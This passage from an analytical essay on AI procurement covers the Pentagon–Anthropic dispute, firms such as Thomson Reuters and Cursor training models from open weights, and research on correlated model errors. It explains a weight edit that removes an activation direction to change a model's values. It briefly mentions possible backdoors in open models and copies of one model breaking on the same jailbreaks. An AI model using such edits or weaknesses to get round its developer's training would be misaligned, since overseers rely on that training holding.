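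The Department argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in a statement carried by WFMD that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Department objected to a supplier having a say over military decisions, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the Department call it in real time to request exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the Department with the general argument that a vendor who reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical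 system creates uncertainty in operations.

If both sides meant what they said, the two prohibitions would seldom have stopped anything the Department wanted to do. The disagreement was about who decides unclear cases, such as whether a drone counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets but an officer has three seconds to object. If only the law forbids autonomous weapons, the Department's lawyers decide first, but if the contract forbids them too, Anthropic can claim that the Department broke its agreement.

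A bargaining example suggests why the talks failed over limits that both sides expected to matter so rarely. Suppose Claude is worth 9 to the Department with the limits and 10 without them, the next vendor's model is worth 7, and Anthropic would lose 3 in things it cares about by dropping the limits. Keeping the limits leaves a gain of 2 to divide (9 − 7), while dropping them leaves nothing (10 − 3 − 7). On these numbers the two should have signed with the limits in place, unless accepting the limits meant a loss of more than 2 to the Department elsewhere, for instance because other vendors would then ask for limits of their own. Hegseth's order of January 9 suggests that the Department cared about this, since it set one rule for all its vendors. Anthropic likewise wanted to keep its two prohibitions for every buyer.

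On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

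OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a direct competitor, so his criticism alone doesn't show how restrictive the layer is.

### Two rulings on a model its maker cannot reach

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version.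 Lin left the Department free to buy AI from another supplier.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain uses. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that on this view the training alone could constrain the Department, even if Anthropic had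 no access to the model after deployment.

This is correct as a description of AI models, since a private, frozen copy still carries whatever its developer trained into it, and the buyer can't negotiate that out after delivery. But the evidence that Claude Gov's training would interfere with military use is weak. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency and on an objection by Anthropic to a possible operation. The refusal appears to be the one at the CDC, which was using the commercial version. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before the sanctions that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

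At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" (reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is true of every developer's large models, including the ones the Department could buy instead, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation a spectacular overreach. Lin saw the motive as retaliation for speech, while the appeals court saw a response to failed contract talks.

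Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, notes that such petitions usually fail but thinks this one has better odds than most. Meanwhile, the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

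On November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, and complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His complaint doesn't fit the record well. Lin's ruling lists only the two prohibitions as sticking points, and RedState describes Anthropic as permitting weapons development.

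### Which buyers get exceptions, and what they receive

The buyers known to have obtained looser rules are government agencies and organizations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Developers write their general rules for customers they don't know, but these buyers can show who they are and why they need a capability that would be dangerous in other hands. Large companies may well negotiate terms that never become public. An ordinary insurer has less need for exceptions, since the rules that override its system prompt rarely restrict what an agent must do on a claims call.

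Spending alone explains little of the Department's bargaining power. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, whereas Anthropic estimated that the sanctions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Most of the loss would have been revenue from other customers, and more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic in alarm. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a principal controls only its own offer to the agent. Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic would have let one principal cut off the others' payments. Anthropic had given up most of its limits in negotiation, but it kept the last two despite the threat. Lin's injunction has since blocked the wider ban.

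An exception also gives a buyer less than an agent of its own. It expands what the model or the contract allows, but the model still behaves as the developer trained it to. A defender with Mythos 5.1 can get help with a vulnerability that Fable 5.1 would refuse to discuss, but nobody has trained the model to score well on that defender's own measure. The Department came closer to having its own agent with Claude Gov, because it controlled the installation, tested each version and could refuse an update, but it could not write the grader. Claude Gov also serves other agencies, since Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to supply it to all three branches of government.

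Exceptions can also affect people outside the negotiation. Anthropic's two prohibitions protect Americans whom the government might watch and people whom a weapon might kill. If Anthropic grants an exception, their protection depends on the law and the buyer's restraint.

Hegseth replied to Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors. Changing vendors replaces one developer's rules and training with another's. A buyer that wants to decide for itself what the training rewards needs weights it is free to modify.

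## Training a firm's own model from open weights

A firm that downloads a model's weights can train the model without needing the developer to approve the data, the grader or the result. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, did this to build Thomson, a language model it launched in August 2026 for use in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. The paper *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes what each step does and what it costs.

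### How Thomson Reuters built its model

A firm first chooses a model to start from. Thomson Reuters compared open models on its own evaluations and picked Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for any one token. The team started from the finished assistant to keep the abilities that Alibaba's post-training had added.

It then changed the model's values. The team wrote politically sensitive prompts and neutral ones from the same range of topics, and recorded the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) just before it began each answer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $v$ that goes with the unwanted behavior. If $W$ is a weight matrix that writes into the internal state, the simplest edit is

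$$W' = W-\lambda\,v\,v^{\top}W,$$

which removes a fraction $\lambda$ of whatever the matrix writes along $v$ and leaves everything else alone. Chen, Parker and colleagues refined this edit so that it disturbed other behavior less. They followed it with preference tuning, in which the preferred answers reflected a constitution that an open public project had drafted. A customer on OpenAI's platform could do the preference tuning but not the edit, which requires reading the model's internal state and rewriting its weights.

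The team then pretrained the model further. The team and a supplier, DatologyAI, cut over 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text to 200 billion. About a third of these came from company documents such as case law, regulatory filings and news. Another third was synthetic text that a model wrote by rephrasing those documents, and the rest was general material meant to keep the model being trained from forgetting what it already knew.

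Simple adapters fell short because of forgetting. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters first tried low-rank adapters, which improved the model on the tasks it was trained for but made it worse at others. The Thomson project team tested adapters again, along with slower and shorter training. Each method protected the model's general abilities but weakened its legal learning to a similar extent. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped the extra pretraining.

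The team's solution was to train hard and then undo most of the change. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before the extra pretraining and $\theta_1$ for the weights after it, the merged model uses

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, a weight that training moved from 0.50 to 0.60 ends up at 0.53 after merging. Chen, Parker and colleagues tried four learning rates and four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens, and merged each result with the original weights in different proportions. Aggressive training with a small $\alpha$ beat gentle training on both legal and general tests. They call this surprising and don't fully explain it.

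The last stage of training used preference pairs and then reinforcement learning with the company's own graders. One grader checked whether each citation existed in a legal database and whether the cited source supported the claim. OpenAI's platform could not have run this check because it gives Python graders no network access. In the first phase of reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Thomson, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from about 47 to 65 percent, and the share without a citation fell from 13 to about 1 percent.

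The process took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B, and Thomson Reuters expects to repeat it. Kardos-Nyheim (2026) writes in *How we built Thomson* that the company had already changed the base model many times and will do so again as open models improve.

### What the training improved and damaged

The company tested Thomson against its base and against commercial models on the same prompts. The scores below are percentages.

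| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

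Thomson came within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. The comparison left out Claude Fable 5, which was released two months before Thomson's launch. Thomson improved on its base model by a large margin on legal assignments with many steps, but only by a small margin on research reports, where every model had the same search tools.

The table in Chen, Parker and colleagues' paper shows losses in coding, factuality and robustness, though they describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting. The robustness score combines two tests. One checks whether a model notices that a legal question lacks a necessary fact, and Thomson improved on it, from 52.7 to 57.9. The other checks whether a model refuses when a user tells it to draft an argument from an overruled precedent. If the score is a simple average of the two, Thomson fell from about 81 to 63 on the second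 test, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99. The training made Thomson better at following instructions, which may be why it also complies with more of these requests.

Legal training improved Thomson's model on some work it didn't target, such as general tasks with tools (85.5 to 89.1), but made the model worse at coding. The sign of $g$, the economists' term for interference between goals, therefore differs between pairs of goals even within one company's model.

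Most of this evidence comes from Thomson Reuters, whose experts wrote the more than 11,000 questions in 20 of the benchmarks. On seven public legal benchmarks, the average rose from 63.2 to 69.6. The company also ran a blind study in which experts rated over 3,000 conversations and preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson could search licensed legal databases and the Reuters archive, while its rivals had the open web, so the study measures the value of the databases as much as that of the training. Vernier (2026) cautions in *Thomson Reuters entraîne sa propre IA juridique* that the performance claims are the company's own.

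An independent test on Thai law, *NitiBench+* (2026), had less encouraging results. It compares nine models that had extra training on Thai or legal text with a base or sibling model. The extra training made little difference when the models answered from memory. One of them, a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash from the developer Z.ai, scored below its base from memory but improved when it could search the law in force. *NitiBench+* finds that an open model does better with a stronger base and a search tool that it actually uses. These results don't refute Thomson Reuters, whose program may have been much larger than the ones in the test, but they suggest that a firm should try a better base and good search before it pays for more pretraining.

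### Cursor and C3 AI

Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents that write and test software. According to Cursor, it used more than twenty times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for its first coding model, Composer, and added continued pretraining for Composer 2. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on Cursor's own code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the model at 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and attributes the results mainly to scaling up training that closely matches the product. Cursor trained the model with the same kind of tools that its customers' agents use.

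Its successor, Composer 2.5, was trained the same way. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes rewards for brief and elegant answers as well as for working code. Padded answers waste users' time, and Cursor could include that directly in the performance measure.

Federico Cassano of Cursor argues that a model's weights have finite capacity, so a model that uses all of it for software engineering in one product can be both better and cheaper to run. He made this argument with Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a Cursor supplier, on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*), and all three companies gain if other companies agree. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Thomson, which improved at several things it had not trained for.

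Cursor has since moved from building on open models to developing its own. It was short of computing power, so it made a deal to train on SpaceX's machines, and then became part of SpaceX. Its next model has no open base, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that training it takes ten to twenty times as much computation as Cursor's earlier models did.

C3 AI, which sells business software, trained its own model, Narwhal, because its programmers use an in-house system for describing data. General models had never learned this system, since it does not appear in public text. Lorica reports that a model with search over C3's documentation passed 11 percent of the company's internal coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60 percent but needed roughly two minutes per answer. C3 now uses Narwhal for coding, documentation and customer support on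 its platform, and has built five generations of it as better open base models appeared. The figures come from C3's own account, and Lorica's summary does not give Narwhal's score on the same tests.

### Powers the original developer loses

Alibaba cannot retire the Thomson model, replace it overnight, raise its price or block a training run, and it doesn't see what lawyers type into the model. Thomson Reuters now controls all of this and chooses the performance measure for every training stage after the base model. In common-agency terms, Thomson Reuters is the only principal still adding rewards.

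A firm that trains its own model from open weights still depends on its suppliers. Chen, Parker and colleagues admit that they had no control over the data Alibaba used for pretraining, and that anyone who modifies a model later can hardly change its architecture. They also cite early research suggesting that some properties from pretraining may resist later training. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that Senator Tom Cotton has warned of possible backdoors in Chinese open models, naming Cursor and Airbnb among the American companies that use them. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of training its models on Claude's answers. If this is true of the model that Thomson Reuters chose, some of that model's behavior may come from Anthropic, which competes with Thomson Reuters.

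A licence can also keep the original developer involved. Moonshot confirmed reports that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison 2026). Cursor therefore depended on Moonshot's permission and Fireworks' machines even though the weights were public.

Thomson Reuters still buys from developers. Joel Hron, its chief technology officer, told Lorica that the company's own model, Thomson, handles about 5 to 10 percent of the AI work inside CoCounsel, mainly the review of large sets of documents. For the rest, the company is one of many customers using Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and some smaller ones.

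Thomson Reuters may soon have customer firms of its own. Hron says that large law firms and corporations have asked about direct access to Thomson, and some want to fine-tune it on their own data (LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026)). Two law firms that did so would share a base model from Thomson Reuters, as Travelers and State Farm share one from OpenAI, and Thomson Reuters would have chosen how that base handles legal work.

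### What the route costs

Thomson Reuters (2026) gives a budget of $40 million for Thomson in its launch announcement, covering talent and compute. Chen, Parker and colleagues put the total at about the same amount, including payments to experts and suppliers, and estimate that the final training run of the large model cost under $450,000, or about 1 percent of the total. Most of the money went into research, infrastructure and experiments over a longer period, and the company can reuse much of this for the next model.

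Their record of chip use shows where the final run spent its time.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's values | 210 | 0.2% |
| Continued pretraining | 36,300 | 41% |
| Preference tuning | 1,000 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with graders | 50,500 | 57% |

At $450,000 for about 88,000 GPU-hours, each hour cost at most about $5, so the computing for the step that changed the model's values cost around $1,000. This excludes the cost of the experts who wrote answers for that step.

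People are the larger expense. The technical team had up to three dozen engineers and scientists, and experienced lawyers worked full-time for months on rubrics listing what a correct answer to a hard question must contain. Kardos-Nyheim adds thousands of hours that lawyers spent choosing between pairs of answers. Experts can still disagree, and he cites a study in which three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by almost two points on average. A company that trains on such scores without resolving the disagreements teaches its model an average of several standards, much as post-training on the preferences of many users does. So owning the model gives a firm an agent with one principal only if the firm has first decided what it wants.

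If an insurer spent $40 million on its own model, used it for four years, and cut its AI bill in half, it would need to have been paying developers $20 million a year to break even, before counting any retraining. A smaller project could cost far less, but the insurer would also have less to teach a model than Westlaw's owner does. Ten million recorded claims calls of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, but most of the calls would be much alike. Westlaw's case law contains knowledge that a general model may lack, whereas claims calls mostly show a model how to behave, which it can learn from examples or graders without extra pretraining.

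Companies that sell help with this work have an interest in making it look easier and more necessary. DatologyAI co-wrote the data selection part of the Thomson paper. River AI raised $1.1 billion in August 2026 to let companies train and keep their own models, according to The Next Web. Amazon's Nova Forge offers partly trained versions of Amazon's own models and the tools to continue training them. Reddit used it to build a model for moderating posts, and reports that the model misses fewer threats. Reddit gained more control over the training than ordinary fine-tuning allows, but it still depends on Amazon because Nova is not an open model.

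How much a firm gives up by starting from an open model depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Kardos-Nyheim puts the lag at a few months, citing October 2025 and May 2026 analyses by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The lag looks longer in Thomson's case. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe its base model as roughly equal to the best models of November 2025, and Thomson came out nine months later. They say their training made up for as much as seven months of progress, but none in coding.

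The gap reopens whenever developers release a better model, and the firm has to repeat its training on a newer base to close it. Composer 2.5 still used Kimi K2.5 after Moonshot had released K2.6. Chen, Parker and colleagues suggest that a firm could escape this dependence by starting each generation from its own previous model until the original base hardly matters. The firm would then have to make all further progress in general ability itself, without the free improvements from each new open base.

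### When the law treats the model as the firm's own

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, including documentation and a public summary of the training data. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative criterion for when a firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The modification must have used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for an original that the Act classes as a systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

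Chen, Parker and colleagues calculated the computation for Thomson by a method in the same guidelines. They multiplied the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. For the extra pretraining this is

$$128\times 1{,}021{,}968\times 2.25\times10^{15}\times 0.85\approx 2.5\times10^{23}$$

operations, and all the stages together come to $4.6\times10^{23}$. Whether this makes Thomson Reuters a provider depends on what it knows about Alibaba's training.

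| Computation behind the base | Threshold | Is Thomson above it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $3.3\times10^{23}$ | Yes |
| $3\times10^{24}$ | $10^{24}$ | No |
| Unknown, base not a systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{22}$ | Yes, by a factor of 14 |
| Unknown, base a systemic risk | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | No |

The dividing line is a base model whose training took about $1.4\times10^{24}$ operations. A company is much more likely to count as a provider if it knows nothing about an ordinary base model than if it can show how large that model's training was.

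The counting method also matters. Another common estimate assumes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. For 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, this gives $2\times10^{22}$ operations, a twelfth of the chip method's figure for the same stage. A firm that counted its own work by chips and estimated Alibaba's by tokens would greatly overstate its share.

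Cursor's case looks clearer. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5 was Cursor's own training. If the other 15 percent was Moonshot's training of the base model, Cursor used more than five times as much computation as Moonshot, well past the one-third mark. The figure is secondhand, and the review may count the computation differently.

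The test measures computation, not how much the model's behavior changed. The step that changed the values of Thomson's base model took about $5\times10^{20}$ operations and raised its political neutrality score from 51.5 to 85.3. A firm that did only this would fall far below even the lowest threshold, and the model would still legally be Alibaba's.

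## What customized models still share through pretraining

The AI Act's test counts the computation that went into a modified model, but a firm that pays for customization cares more about how the model behaves. Suppose Travelers and State Farm each fine-tuned the same base model on their own claims calls. Their assistants would greet callers differently and ask questions in a different order, but they might still misread the same policy clause in the same way because both learned to read from the same pretraining.

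Researchers look for this kind of overlap mainly in wrong answers. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so that agreement is weak evidence of a common source. Models can be wrong in more ways than they can be right, which makes a shared wrong answer stronger evidence.

### How to measure shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, models that choose at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

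Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also adjust for accuracy. Let two models get shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the questions right, with $m$ options per question. If the models were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, they would give the same answer on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

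of the questions. If they actually give the same answer on a share $c_{\text{obs}}$, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

This is 0 for models that agree no more than independence predicts, and 1 for models that always answer alike. (Goel and colleagues' full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The one here uses only the chosen answer.)

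Suppose the two insurers' tuned models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions about coverage, and each gets 800 right. The last column of the table shows imaginary test results.

| Number of questions | If independent | If independent, but some questions are harder | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 693 | 740 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 93 | 140 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 13 | 31 | 105 |

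On Kim and colleagues' measure, the models give the same wrong answer on 105 of their 140 joint errors (75 percent), compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On the adjusted measure, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.845 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653, so $\kappa$ is 0.55.

The middle column comes from an objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Some questions are hard for every model, so models will fail together on them even if they have nothing in common. In the example, 700 questions are easy (each model gets 95 percent right) and 300 are hard (45 percent). Each model's accuracy is still 80 percent, but two independent models would now both be wrong on 93 questions instead of 40, and $\kappa$ drops to 0.44. Jo and colleagues made a similar correction to two large public sets of test results. Most of the apparent similarities shrank, and some became slightly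 negative.

The correction Jo and colleagues use can also hide real similarity, because the only way to learn which questions are hard is to see which ones models get wrong. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the similarity between them could not be distinguished from noise, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies. If the two insurers compared only their own assistants, a weakness inherited from the shared base would look like a set of hard questions. They would need a model with a different base to tell the difference.

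### An early test of shared components

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people, as when every employer's software rejects the same job applicant. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the insurers' example, it would be 140/40, or 3.5.

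The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data, using records of German loans and answers to a US census survey. The models for different predictions either all trained on exactly the same records or each trained on its own records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two setups, but the models that shared records generally failed more of the same people. There were exceptions, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

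Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of a shared base model by building two classifiers for photos of celebrities, one to detect earrings and one to detect necklaces. Some versions started from CLIP, a general image model, and others were trained from scratch. Surprisingly, the versions trained from scratch failed on the same photos most often. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the small photo collection. An insurer that trained a model from scratch on a narrow set of claims data could have the same problem.

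Among the versions that did use CLIP, those that kept its weights frozen and trained only a small classifier on top shared more failures than those that retrained everything. The same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. But a method that left 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced about as much overlap in failures as one that retrained all of them. The share of weights a firm leaves unchanged is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's behavior stays the same. Low-rank adapters, for example, add few numbers to the base model but may still change its behavior a good deal.

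These were small classifiers that did different tasks, so they are only a loose guide to two chat assistants that do the same one.

### Same base, different tuning

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer to the insurers' case. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two datasets. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

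They then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In one anchoring test, the model decides what share of a budget to allocate. In a second version, the model must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. It gets a positive score if its average answer is higher in the second version. Anchoring could matter on a claims call, since a caller might name a large sum before the assistant estimates the damage.

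Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. Measured across all 32 bias scores, models with different bases were about 12 percent farther apart on average than models with the same base, while models with different tuning data were only about 4 percent farther apart than models with the same data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

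The base mattered more than the tuning, but the 12 percent gap was not wide, and the groups overlapped. Changing only the random seed moved some biases from strong to nearly zero. The models were also small by current standards, and Itzhak and colleagues used adapters and a reduced data set to save money. But the design compares pairs of models that share a base with pairs that don't, so it avoids the argument about what independent models would look like.

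Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a study of refusals, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They report that two separately post-trained copies of one small pretrained model failed on nearly the same prompts (a correlation of 0.984), while copies from two pretraining runs on the same data matched less well (0.811).

This has consequences for firms that rely on one another to catch mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let $q_B$ be the chance that a model tuned from base $B$ gets a certain question wrong. If $k$ firms tune the same base independently, the chance that all of them get it wrong is the average of $q_B^k$ over the possible bases. If each firm has a separately trained base, it is the average of $q_B$, raised to the power $k$. The average of the powers is never smaller than the power of the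 average:

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[q_B^k\big]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}_B[q_B]\big)^k.$$

Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot for a rare type of flood exclusion. A model tuned from such a base gets a question about that exclusion wrong 90 percent of the time, and any other model gets it wrong 5 percent of the time. A single insurer has a 13.5 percent chance of error whether it shares a base with other insurers or has its own. The chance that five insurers all get the question wrong is about 5.9 percent if they share a base, and about 0.004 percent if each has its own. Rerunning the fine-tuning with a new seed generally won't repair a blind spot in the base, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* points out. An insurer could train specifically on flood exclusions, but it would first have to know about the blind spot.

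### Separate bases, similar mistakes

There is good evidence that separately trained base models have related faults, contrary to what the flood example assumes. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of test results, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other with 71 models and about 14,000. In the first, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choices. In the second, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent.

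When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or a base architecture. In the collection of 349 models, a shared developer raised that likelihood by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. But accuracy could matter more. In the collection of 71, the likelihood was 13.5 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

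Models sold under different brands may share a base model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Having an unusual architecture did not seem to make a model's mistakes much less similar. Developers probably train their models on much of the same public text, and some also train on the answers of other developers' models. These overlaps may explain the similarity, but Goel and colleagues made only a preliminary search for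 causes.

Jo and colleagues' objection about question difficulty applies to these results too. Kim and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, and acknowledge that some questions may be harder than others. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether their own correction for difficulty removed a false similarity or hid a real one. The safest reading is that a separate base model reduces the overlap, but nobody has yet measured well by how much.

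How much shared errors harm a customer depends on how many firms the customer deals with. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for the job. If all 20 employers used the same model, the same quarter would get every interview and 75 percent would get none. A driver reports an accident to only one insurer, so the driver suffers no extra harm if another insurer's assistant, such as State Farm's, makes the same error. Someone shopping for coverage might approach several insurers and, like the job applicant, could be harmed by the same error at each.

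In the same simulations, employers as a group hired the best people when each used one of the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected models did. A firm that switched to a less accurate base model just to be different could easily end up worse off.

Shared errors can also reach a firm through the model it uses as a grader. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A customer that used an OpenAI model as the judge in OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning may have rewarded mistakes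 that its tuned model shared with the judge. A firm that trains from open weights can choose a judge from another developer.

### How deep tuning goes

If a tuned model stops doing something, it may have lost the ability or may just rarely use it. The difference matters to a firm because a hidden ability can come back. Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning makes shallow changes. Itzhak and colleagues cite earlier work in which a thousand good examples brought out strong abilities in a pretrained model, and other work in which tuning strengthened mechanisms already built in pretraining. Goel and colleagues mention a finding that training meant to erase knowledge worked much like training a model to refuse. An insurer that taught its assistant never to discuss medical questions would probably not have removed what the model knows about medicine.

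Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how far examples can change a model's answers. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 dealt with time, but when asked for metaphors about time, the tuned model most often used a river. They then added one example for each of five topics. If the example used an image that the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of its answers. If it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1 to 12 percent. They also tried an example comparing time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up this comparison and still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers.

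This fits Chen and colleagues' formula, in which an answer that the base rarely gives needs a larger bonus.

Fortier and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that tuning can amplify a tendency but not introduce one, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the training data repeated it five to seven times. A firm's training data repeats its habits far more often than that. If 500 transcripts all show a claims handler asking about injuries before asking about the car, the tuned model will almost certainly learn to do the same. A rule that appears in only one transcript may well have no effect unless the base model already tended to follow it.

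Researchers disagree about which training stage makes models so alike. Fortier and colleagues attribute the similarity to pretraining, while *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that most earlier studies attribute it to post-training. The answer makes no difference to a firm on a developer's platform, which controls neither stage, but it matters to a firm that uses open weights. If post-training is responsible and the developer has published a model that has only been through pretraining, the firm can avoid much of the similarity by starting from that model.

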